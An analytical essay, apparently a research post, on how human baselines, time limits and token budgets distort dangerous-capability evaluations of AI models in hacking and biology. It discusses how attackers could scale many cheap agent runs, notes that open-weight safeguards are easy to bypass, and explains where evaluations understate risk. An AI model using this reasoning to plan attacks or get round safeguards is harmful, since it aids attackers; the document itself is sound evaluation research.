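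The pay is a weaker reason than it seems to suspect that the measured times are too long. According to Witkin, the fastest person to complete a task successfully earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on it. Someone paid $80 an hour would earn a $160 bonus on a task that averaged two hours. Taking an extra hour would earn them $80 but could lose them the bonus, and they would gain nothing if they could have spent that hour on another task at the same rate. METR expects its payment scheme to make the measured times too short, if anything.

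Some specialists cannot or will not help test dangerous capabilities. A virologist may not want to help build a test related to weapons, and a government hacker may not be allowed to. If the most skilled specialists don't take part, the remaining group will be slower and solve less, which makes the model look stronger than it should. This is the safer error when an AI developer is arguing that its model lacks a dangerous capability, but it can also lead the developer to announce that the model has overtaken experts when it has overtaken only those willing to take part. The direction of the error is less clear when software developers refuse to work without AI, because their absence could make the measured times longer or shorter.

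### When a rough baseline is good enough

METR says it kept its samples small because designing tasks and timing people are very expensive, so it did only as much as it needed to establish the trend. AISI has only a few human completion times for its six longest cyber tasks, but still considers human baselines more objective than the alternatives.

A small sample is defensible when the question is how fast AI is improving, or when the gap between a model and people is large. GPT-5.5's 52% on the virology test is so far above the experts' average of 22% that having only 36 virologists hardly matters. A rough baseline is also much better than a guess, since four timed attempts at a task usually show how long it takes more accurately than one expert's estimate.

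The defence is much weaker when a model is close to a threshold, because a twofold error can then change the result. Rankings based on small groups are also less certain than they look. One agent outperformed nine of ten professionals on a university network, which is consistent with outperforming anywhere from 56% to nearly all such professionals.

Researchers may also reuse a rough baseline for purposes that need more precision. Tadepalli uses METR's task times to study whether AI research could accelerate itself, which requires estimating how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times take more than four hours. The estimated exponent, which is higher when long tasks are rarer, is 1.31 using those 15 tasks but 0.52 using all 27 that take more than one hour.

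### Getting more from the available experts

The simplest remedy is to put more people on fewer tasks. METR's basic pay is $50 to $100 an hour, so having three people spend eight hours each on a task costs $1,200 to $2,400 before bonuses, and having thirty people do so costs $12,000 to $24,000. Halving the error in an estimate of how long a task typically takes requires four times as many people.

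On a fixed budget, testing more people on each task also means using fewer tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, often a factor of two in each direction. An evaluator who can pay for 60 attempts should therefore choose 20 tasks with three people each over two tasks with thirty each. But if a safety case depends on one bottleneck, such as a laboratory step that novices supposedly can't do, it would be better to have thirty people attempt that step.

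Giving people some of the same tasks helps to distinguish hard tasks from slow people. Say Ana takes 30 minutes on task 1 and 60 on task 2, while Ben takes 60 minutes on task 1 and 90 on task 3. Task 3 took longer than task 2, but Ben was half as fast as Ana on the task they share, so task 3 would probably take her about 45 minutes, making it easier than task 2. One shared task is too little to rely on, so each person has to do several. This takes more of each expert's time and is difficult when the tasks require different specialisms.

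A hierarchical model goes further by using the results of similar tasks to improve the estimate for each one. Nguyen and Fithian use such a model for AI results, in which a task's difficulty depends on its human time, its family and a component of its own. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. An evaluator could apply the same idea to people's times. In a simple version, the weight on a task's own results is

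w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is how much typical times differ between tasks in a family, σ is how much people differ on one task, and n is the number of people. Both spreads are in logarithms. The rest of the weight goes to the family's average.

Suppose tasks in a family typically take an hour, but two people average two hours on one of them. If σ is METR's 0.78 and τ is 0.5, w is 0.45 and the estimate for that task is 82 minutes. If ten people had averaged two hours, w would be 0.80 and the estimate 105 minutes. Adjusting estimates this way takes no extra expert time, but it requires data on many tasks and more assumptions. It can also hide an unusual task by moving its estimate closer to those of other tasks in the family, which is a serious drawback if the unusual task is the bottleneck.

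None of these methods corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Reweighting can, if the sample includes some people from the underrepresented groups. Suppose 15 graduates of leading universities solve 60% of a suite and five other professionals solve 30%, for an overall rate of 52.5%. If such graduates make up a fifth of the profession, the reweighted rate is 36%. But five people then account for 80% of the weight, so the estimate is less biased but much less certain. Reweighting also can't account for a group of specialists if all of them refused to take part.

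The easiest remedy is to report ranges, along with how many people took part, how the evaluator found them and how many declined. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to state at least how long participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also say how they motivated participants and how long a typical question took. A reported range may be too wide to support the claim the developer wanted to make.

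## How participants' time, motives and resources differ from attackers'

Even a large, representative sample of practitioners shows only what they can do under a study's conditions. METR pays people for up to eight hours per task, RAND's participants had eight hours, and virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Real cyberattacks involve dozens of steps across many machines, and AISI notes that they take human experts many hours, days or weeks. Attackers may also have colleagues, tools they have bought, and far more to gain than a participant's fee.

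Extra time lets people solve more tasks, so a short time limit makes the human score too low. Suppose apprentices solve 8 of 20 tasks in eight hours and would solve 13 in a month, while a model solves 10. The model outscores the apprentices in the study but would score below apprentices who had a month. This error is the safer one for an inability argument because it overstates the model's ability relative to people's. Comparing apprentices who have a month with a model that had to stop after an hour would be misleading, because it corrects only the human side.

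Testing people one at a time also makes the human score too low for comparisons with a group. In Lin and colleagues' study, the ten professionals together found far more vulnerabilities than any of them found alone. But testing a model on a whole attack can make it look safer than it is, because a group may need the model for only the part that none of its members can do. A model that can manage only one of an attack's five stages will fail the test and score far below a practitioner, but it will let a group that can already do the other four carry out the attack.

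An attacker with money can also buy a stolen password instead of breaking in. A model that fails the first step of a test never reaches the later steps, some of which it might have managed. AISI partly avoids this problem by starting its cyber ranges (simulated company networks) after the attacker has gained access.

Study participants work on the target they are given, while attackers can choose whom to attack and when, and need only one success. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists these differences among the advantages of offence. If a model can break into only 1% of companies, an attacker who uses it against 200 of them has an 87% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. An average success rate on assigned targets therefore understates the danger.

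Tests without defenders have the opposite bias, making both people and models look more capable than they would be against a guarded network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured this by adding AI agents as defenders to simulated networks. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders, depending on the network and the model, and 0% to 55% of the time with them. A defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 protected all 15 machines on one network, but on another it only slowed the attackers and reduced the number of machines they took over by 45%.

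### How the time limit changes the ranking

Whether human experts or AI agents score higher can depend on how much time they are given. METR's 2024 paper introducing RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, compared human experts with the best AI agents of the day. When both had two hours per problem, the agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

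The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did, so a two-hour study would have found the agents far ahead, and a 32-hour study would have found them far behind. But the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the human result reflects several people working for a day each. One expert working for four days might have done better or worse.

Newer models have overtaken the experts at eight hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles results METR has published since. A run counts as a success if it reaches METR's target, the experts' eight-hour average.

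| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Progress has been uneven, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in only 25% of runs. These pass-or-fail results don't show how far Opus 4.6 exceeded the target, so people with 32 hours might still beat it.

### What a larger token budget does for the model

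Evaluators limit models too, usually by capping the number of tokens they can use. A cap that is too low makes the model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look stronger. In the Lyptus study of hacking, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million (The Decoder). If a developer had promised extra safeguards at eight hours, only the test with the larger budget would have triggered them.

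AISI found a similar effect on its own cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts the 80% time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI has kept the lower cap for its main trend so that it can compare models over time, but this hides some of the progress because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Among models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

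Larger token budgets also improve models' performance on long attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Getting this benefit takes no particular technical skill, so an unskilled attacker can pay for it.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so token caps affect them most. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. AISI now estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours (its earlier estimate was 14), and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An attempt that runs out of tokens is therefore like a censored attempt by a person, because it shows only that the model would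 have needed more. However, token use tracks task length only loosely. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest self-contained tasks within 2.5 million tokens each.

Extra tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit and seeing whether it got in. An agent can't check a virology protocol this way unless someone tries it in a laboratory. A modest token budget may therefore be fair for written biology questions but too small for hacking. Evaluators can find a large enough budget by raising it until the score stops rising.

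### Equal hours, equal money or the attacker's budget

Giving people and models the same number of hours makes sense for RE-Bench, where much of the time goes to experiments that run no faster for an agent than for a person. It makes less sense for hacking. Agents usually work faster than people, and one person can run a hundred of them at once, so an eight-hour limit that constrains a practitioner hardly constrains an attacker who uses AI.

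An evaluator can instead match the cost of the human's work to the cost of the model's runs. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional penetration tester at $60 an hour, or $480 for an eight-hour day. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens. One day of the tester's work therefore costs as much as about 48 runs.

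Suppose the practitioner has a 50% chance of solving a task in eight hours, and the model has only a 5% chance in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 48 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^48 ≈ 0.91

For the same money, a model that fails 19 times out of 20 is more likely to solve the task than the practitioner is.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, has proposed comparing cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In this example, it is $200 for the model and $960 for the practitioner. The model would cost less per success even if it succeeded only 1.1% of the time.

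These figures depend on two generous assumptions. Hard tasks probably cost more than average, and AISI's most expensive runs cost nearly $60. At that price, $480 buys eight runs, and the chance of at least one success falls to 34%. Repeated attempts at a task also tend to end the same way, so the runs may not be independent. Evaluators therefore need to repeat runs on the task that matters instead of calculating the result from an average.

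Matching costs shows whether a model is cheaper than hiring a practitioner. An inability argument has to show something else, that an attacker couldn't succeed with whatever budget they have. The attackers described in safety policies and research can afford many runs:

| Attacker | Budget | Runs at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert in Goemans and colleagues' template | $1,000 | 100 |
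| Lone security specialist in RAND's tiers | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| Computer science undergraduate in Magic's policy | $1 million | 100,000 |

Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 5 or 100 attempts, better reflects how many attempts an attacker can sustain. At AISI's prices, even the poorest attacker in the table can afford 100 attempts, so five are too few for a hacking test.

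No evaluator will do 100,000 runs, so results at the largest budgets have to be extrapolated. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If that continued, the model would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens, and a run would cost about $130 at the same price per token. The success rate might level off before then, so an extrapolation like this is better for showing that a test's budget was too small than for predicting what an attacker would achieve.

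Whether an attacker can use all these attempts depends on the work. Dozens of failed break-ins may alert a company's security team, but an attacker who has a copy of a program can privately search it for flaws as often as they like. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents write exploits in six scenarios. The agents produced more than 40 exploits, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario. For this kind of work, the number of attempts an attacker can pay for is probably a better guide to what they can achieve than the success rate of a single run.

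### Whether attackers try harder

One objection to human baselines is that study participants have little reason to persist. Lyptus Research advertised its study as short-term paid work with research impact and technical challenges. Someone who joins for those reasons loses little by giving up on a task after an hour, whereas a criminal who expects a large ransom might carry on for weeks. In METR's data, boredom and interruptions account for some of the human failures.

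If so, baselines understate what determined practitioners can do, which is again the safer error when arguing that a model lacks a capability. The difference in determination is a bigger problem in uplift trials, because persistence may change how much AI helps. In Active Site's cell culture task, the benefit of AI was slightly larger among people who attended most sessions, but this is weak evidence, since regular attendance isn't the same as an attacker's determination.

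The usual reply is that most real attackers are limited too. They have to hide their work, which makes it harder to hire people, buy equipment or ask for help. Many also have little skill. Sperisen and colleagues point out that "script kiddies" previously needed other people's attack programs to exploit even well-known flaws. Motivated and well-funded attackers also make basic mistakes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it used a vaccine strain and caused no known infections.

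This reply is convincing about the typical attacker, who may well do worse than a paid professional with a clear task and a working computer. It is less convincing about the few who cause the most damage, because they are more likely to have persisted and avoided such mistakes. Motive also matters less when an agent does the work, because the user needs only enough determination to start the agent and pay for it.

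### A lone novice, a criminal group and a state

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's money, expertise, materials and access to rungs on a ladder. An attacker with enough rungs can cause the harm. A model adds some, but whether they are enough depends on what the attacker already has.

A novice working alone has few resources, and in biology probably fewer than a study participant. Active Site gave its novices a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone novice would have to find and pay for. The participants' success rate therefore probably overestimates how often a lone novice would succeed, with or without AI.

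A novice hacker needs little more than a computer and a model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run against AISI's hardest simulated network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The public version wouldn't give a novice the same ability against a real company, because in the test AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

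Safeguards may not keep this ability from novices for long. AISI has found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. If that gap holds, a test of a closed model without safeguards shows roughly what a novice will be able to use half a year later.

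A criminal group differs most from the people in a typical baseline because it can divide the work among specialists, buy access to networks and spend months on many targets. Comparing the model with a single practitioner over eight hours doesn't show what such a group could do with it. Evaluators could instead give the model the resources the group would already have and test it on the steps the group finds hardest. To claim that the model adds little, a developer would have to show that it fails at those steps even with the group's budget, or that the group could already complete them without it.

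States already employ practitioners and experts, so a model weaker than a practitioner may add nothing to their skills but still let them attack far more targets. Heelan expects that the number of tokens states and groups can process, rather than the number of hackers they employ, will soon limit what they can do in hacking. For a state, the cost per success is therefore more informative than whether the model outperforms a person.

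Where the harm also requires physical materials, the gap between states and individuals is much wider. CSIS notes that AI can't supply an ordinary person with enriched uranium, but it might help with design or procurement in a country that already has nuclear scientists and facilities. Tests can't easily rule out this kind of help. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even after extensive evaluations, it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

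## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

Even if baseliners have an attacker's time, money and motives, evaluators could still misjudge a model, because tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models, and vice versa. An inability argument usually depends on human and model difficulty roughly matching. If a model fails tasks that take practitioners an hour, evaluators conclude that it will also fail day-long tasks, often without testing any. AISI uses human times in this way but calls them inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard.

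### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues tested whether tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models, using METR's original suite. For each task, they compared the average success rate across all their models with the time people took. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates, which strongly supports using it as a measure of difficulty.

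The figure is so high partly because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and almost any measure of difficulty would separate a three-second question from an eight-hour research problem. A safety case usually depends on finer distinctions, such as whether a model that fails one-hour tasks will also fail four-hour ones. If an evaluator kept only tasks whose lengths varied a third as much on the logarithmic scale, and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, human time would explain only 31% of the variation.

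The real data show a similar drop. In a comment on LessWrong, chelsea reports that within METR's suite, human time explains 27% of the variation for the questions that take seconds and 48% for the HCAST tasks, or 41% without the HCAST tasks whose times are only estimates. It explains 1% for RE-Bench, but those seven tasks all take about eight hours, so differences in length could explain very little.

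About half the differences between HCAST tasks come from something other than human time, so a model's measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks are close to it in length. This matters for safety thresholds, most of which would fall within HCAST's range of minutes to hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original data, although the best models of 2025 had horizons in that range.

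Different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models' success rates across tasks, which fell to 0.38 after they adjusted for how long the tasks take people. So some tasks are easier or harder for models in general than people's times would predict. Testing several models therefore won't necessarily reveal that a task's difficulty for models differs from its difficulty for people, because the models may all fail it for the same reason.

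### Working out human time from models' results

If models and people agreed closely about difficulty, an evaluator could estimate how long a task takes people just by looking at which models solve it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried this with the results of many models on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. They used a two-parameter model from item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for educational tests:

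P = σ(a × (θ − b))

P is the chance that an AI model solves a task, and σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses. θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. None of these numbers depends on how long people took to do the task.

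Liu and colleagues then compared b with people's times on METR's tasks. Difficulty rose in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. For example, if a difficulty of 1 corresponds to two hours, a model with an ability of 1 would have these chances:

| Difficulty (b) | Human time | Chance of success if a = 1.5 | Chance of success if a = 0.5 |
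|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 minutes | 82% | 62% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 hours | 18% | 38% |

Failing a task with low discrimination is weak evidence about a model's ability, because strong models often fail such tasks and weak ones often pass. METR's formula can't represent differences in discrimination between tasks, because it has a slope for each AI model rather than for each task.

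The 81% figure adds little to METR's own finding, because it comes from the same tasks and human times. Predictions for other benchmarks are a better test. On Cybench's hacking challenges, 92% of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded time. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions increased with annotators' time ranges and matched them much better than guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

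The Cybench result is weaker because Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model had solved. They couldn't estimate the difficulty of those challenges reliably. But leaving them out would exclude any challenge that people solve quickly and no model can solve, which is the strongest kind of evidence against the method.

The other weakness is that Cybench records first-blood times, which are how long the fastest team took to solve each challenge. BRIDGE's time scale comes from METR's baseliners, so its predictions should be close to a typical professional's time, which is probably several times longer. If the predictions match the fastest team's time instead, these challenges are probably easier for models than software tasks that take professionals equally long. A developer who used a model's time horizon on software tasks to argue that it can't hack would then be underestimating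 its hacking ability.

BRIDGE may underestimate models in general. It ranks Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and estimates a 50% horizon of roughly two hours for the best model it covers. That is below even the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.5.

An inability argument would also be circular if it took its human times from BRIDGE, which estimates them from model performance. Models scored almost nothing on METR's task of adding comments to ten files, so BRIDGE would probably estimate that it takes people many hours, although a contractor needed only about an hour and a half. An evaluator who relied on that estimate would wrongly conclude that the models had failed a long task. BRIDGE is more useful for finding such tasks, because a large gap between its estimate and a measured time probably means that the task's difficulty for models differs from its difficulty for people.

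### Messier tasks of the same length

Some of the variation in model performance between tasks of equal length comes from what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake, whether the environment changes while it works, whether an opponent exploits its errors, and whether it has no way to check its answer. The tasks had 3.2 of these factors on average, and none had more than 8. The task of writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

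Each extra messiness factor in an HCAST task lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. The true effect may be smaller, because METR chose factors that it expected to cause models trouble.

Breaking into a defended company network would have many of these factors. If the attack had eight and the test tasks had three, the success rate on the attack would be about 40 points lower than on equally long test tasks, based on METR's figure. Tests on tidy tasks therefore tend to overstate how capable a model would be in a messy attack, which is the safer error when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But some dangerous work, such as looking for flaws in a private copy of a program, is as tidy as any test.

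Models have improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. At that pace, models took about six months to make up for one extra messiness factor.

Making a task messier doesn't always make it harder for a model. METR altered an HCAST task in which the solver has to find a fact in a collection of research papers. It replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones like "my_file", and stopped telling the solver which report contained the answer. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53. With a typical slope, METR's formula predicts that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 would fall from 34% to about 21%, but the actual rate rose to 50%.

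The original instructions called the "ARA report" the "AR report". The model often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. METR did only about a hundred runs, so the rise could be partly luck, but the task clearly wasn't harder for the model in the way it was for people.

### Knowledge

A task that is hard for people may or may not be hard for a model, depending on why people find it hard. Some questions are hard because few people have learned the answer, and these are often easy for a model trained on most of the published literature.

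*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with students on four exams. The exam organisations had already measured how hard each question was for students, testing each medical question on more than 300 of them. Li and colleagues calculated difficulty for models in a similar way, based on which models got each question right.

| Exam | Rank correlation between difficulty for students and for models | Share of students' hardest third that over 90% of models solved | Share of students' easiest third that most models failed |
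|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

The correlation on the medical exam is low partly because over 90% of models solved three quarters of its questions, which leaves few differences in difficulty to compare. The last two columns are therefore more informative. The questions that were hardest for students were often easy for models, and models almost never failed the ones that were easiest for students. For questions like these, predicting model performance from human difficulty errs mostly by underestimating what a model can do, which is the dangerous kind of error.

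Biology tests that are harder for people can also be easier for models. GPT-6 Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, although scientists found ProtocolQA easier. If OpenAI had run only ProtocolQA and assumed that the model would do worse on questions people find harder, it would have underestimated how well the model would do on TroubleshootingBench.

Other studies also find weak agreement, although some use poor measures of human difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from thousands of models on six benchmarks. Difficulty for models had little relation to most of the human measures, and the highest correlation was 0.56. But measures such as school grade, experts' ratings and answer length are only rough guides to how people would do. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 on maths questions,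 also using ratings instead of people's results. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which models took human tests. It concludes that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that how much they preserve varies widely between subjects and tests.

Asking models which questions people find hard doesn't solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' study, the models' predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results, and larger models weren't reliably better at predicting what students found hard. The models were also little better than chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong themselves.

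### Patience and search

Some tasks take people a long time only because there is a lot to do. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of finding information in texts that most people would need days to read, which AI can do quickly. Suppose an analyst needs two weeks to check 5,000 log files for signs of a password, at about a minute per file. A model that fails one-hour hacking puzzles might still do this easily, so human time would greatly overstate the task's difficulty for the model.

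Other tasks take people a long time because they have to try many possibilities before one works. How hard these are for a model depends on whether it can easily check its guesses. If it can, it may get through thousands while a person is still on the first few. By contrast, two of the hardest tasks for their length in METR's suite require the solver to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each attempt to get information about it takes substantial resources. Kwa and colleagues observed that models struggle to tell whether a solution is right when they have no clear feedback.

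A hacking competition shows a similar pattern. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) tested human teams at a 24-hour university event and 12 AI agents on the same 17 new challenges. Each agent paired one of four agent programs with one of three Claude models. On one cryptography challenge, 51% of human teams and 75% of agents succeeded. On a logic challenge, 44% of human teams and 92% of agents did.

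The agents did best when they could write a program, run it and see whether it worked. Together, the 12 agents succeeded in half of their attempts at cryptography challenges but only a sixth of their attempts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Human teams did better than the agents at reverse engineering, but they could use an AI assistant, so these results don't show how hard the challenges are for unaided people.

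An earlier study found the opposite for reverse engineering. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) compared an agent with human teams that had the same total score in picoCTF, a competition aimed at high-school students. The agent did better than those teams in cryptography and reverse engineering, and worse on website and miscellaneous challenges. picoCTF's reverse-engineering challenges mostly required reading source code, which suits language models, while those at the university event often needed complicated tools. Evaluators therefore can't judge from a category as broad as "reverse engineering" whether human difficulty is a good guide to model difficulty.

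### Perception and physical skill

Human time usually understates how hard a task is for models when the task requires sight or manual skill, because people see and use their hands with so little effort. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software. In a physical test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

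*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that can process images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. In one test, they had to pick which of two shapes was a rotated copy of a third, rather than its mirror image. All the models, including GPT-5.3, did about as well as guessing. Even within a single type of test, the correlation between difficulty for children and difficulty for models was mostly positive but small. For example, the children did relatively well at addition and the models at fractions.

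A failure of this kind may also come from the test's set-up. In one of Tang and colleagues' reverse-engineering challenges, the program had to open a window, but the agent's computer had no display. The agent used up its budget trying to make the program run. It solved the challenge after a person told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and prompted it to look at more of the code. An attacker could give the same help or attach a display.

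A model's failure at perception or physical work supports an inability argument only if the attack requires that skill and no person can supply it. A model's inability to use a pipette matters little if the person asking for help can use one. But a novice may lack the necessary laboratory skill and may still be unable to do the work with a model's help, as the gap between written tests and laboratory trials suggests.

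### A ten-minute failure and a ten-hour success

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help with an attack that would take a practitioner 16 hours, because its 50% horizon on a hacking suite is only one hour. In that suite, the model fails to change a setting in a graphical control panel, which takes people ten minutes, but finds a flaw in an encryption scheme, which takes them ten hours.

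Both results are consistent with a one-hour horizon. With METR's average slope, a model with that horizon has a 17% chance of failing a ten-minute task and a 12% chance of solving a ten-hour one. But the two results have very different consequences for the developer's claim.

The failure supports it only weakly. Anyone can operate a control panel, so the attacker would change the setting personally. The failure would be better evidence than a dozen failures on longer tasks if every version of the attack required the control panel and only the model could operate it. It also doesn't imply that the model will fail longer tasks, since the model went on to solve a ten-hour one.

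The success is much stronger evidence against the claim. If the model can repeat it and didn't find the answer online, the success refutes any general statement that the model can't do work that takes practitioners more than an hour. The model's average success rate on ten-hour tasks may still be low, but this doesn't matter if the attack requires the one task the model can do.

Suppose the attack takes ten hours to find a similar flaw, ten minutes to change the setting, and just under six hours of routine work that the attacker already knows how to do. The model can't carry out the whole attack alone, so a narrow claim about autonomous attacks might still hold. But the model can probably do the ten hours of expert work that the attacker couldn't, so the claim that it can't help doesn't hold.

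The time horizon can hide this completely. If a suite has ten tasks that take people 10 minutes and ten that take them 10 hours, one model might solve nine short tasks and one long one, while another solves eight short tasks and two long ones. METR's formula gives both models a 50% horizon of 77 minutes, because the second model's extra failure and extra success cancel out. The second model's 80% horizon is lower, at 10 minutes instead of 21, although it solves twice as many of the long tasks.

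An evaluator can avoid this mistake by listing the tasks on which the model did much better or worse than their length predicts, and working out what made each one hard for people. If the model solves a long task that resembles a step in the attack, the next tests should be more tasks of that kind, however long they take people.

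## Judging a model's result against the baselines

Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 hacking tasks to a different practitioner, with an eight-hour limit, and the practitioners solve 14. A model then gets one attempt at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solves 5. The developer wants to conclude that the model can't carry out an attack that takes a practitioner two days.

With so few attempts, the practitioners' true success rate could be from 48% to 85% (a 95% interval), and the model's from 11% to 47%. The observed gap is 45 percentage points, with an interval of about 14 to 66, so it is probably not due to chance. At most, these results support the claim that the model succeeds less often than practitioners on tasks like these and under these conditions.

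That is already a much weaker claim than the developer wanted to make. The model solved five of the 20 tasks, and how much it would help practitioners depends on which five. If the practitioners also solved all five, the model added nothing to what they could already do. If all five were among the six tasks that the practitioners failed, a practitioner with the model might solve 19 of the 20, and the low score would greatly understate the uplift. The discussion below assumes that the practitioners solved all five.

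To say anything about longer attacks, the developer has to know how long the tasks take. Suppose the evaluator recorded only whether each practitioner succeeded, so the times are experts' estimates. The model's five successes were on tasks estimated at about an hour, and it failed everything longer. The developer can't conclude from this that the model is unable to do tasks that take a practitioner more than four hours, because only about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. If estimates are too short as often as they are too long, each has a 10% chance of being more than four times too short. The chance that at least one of the five tasks actually takes over four hours is then 41%. The developer can still report the comparison of success rates, which doesn't depend on the estimates.

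With two days for each task, the practitioners might have solved some of the six they failed. That would widen the gap between them and the model, so their time limit doesn't undermine the claim that the model is weaker. It does make the model's failures less informative. The model failed 15 tasks, but for six of those nobody knows whether a practitioner could succeed, or even whether the task works. A practitioner has solved each of the other nine, but those tasks all fit into a working day, so failing them shows at most that the model is bad at pieces of a two-day attack.

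The token budget is a more serious problem, because a low budget makes the model look safer. In AISI's example, each doubling of the budget added about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate. At that rate, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would raise this model's success rate from 25% to about 48%, or roughly 10 tasks. The gap between the model and practitioners would shrink to 20 points, with an interval from about −10 to 45, so the developer could no longer say that the model is weaker.

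The result shows only that the model, with one attempt and 2.5 million tokens, solved fewer of these tasks than practitioners did in eight hours, which is of little use in a safety case. The evaluator could check whether the token budget mattered by counting the failed runs that ended because tokens ran out, then running the model again with more. At AISI's average of $10 a run, repeating all 20 tasks with 50 million tokens would cost about $200. The practitioners' time could have cost up to $9,600 at $60 an hour, so it makes little sense to save money on the model's runs.

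### Twenty tries instead of one

An attacker doesn't have to stop after one attempt. If a model has an 8% chance of solving a task and every try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.92^20 ≈ 0.81

In practice, repeated runs are not independent, because each starts with the same model, instructions and tools. If the model lacks a program it needs, or always settles on the same wrong approach, the next run will probably fail too. AISI reports that on its hardest simulated network, two models succeeded in every completed run and a third succeeded in none.

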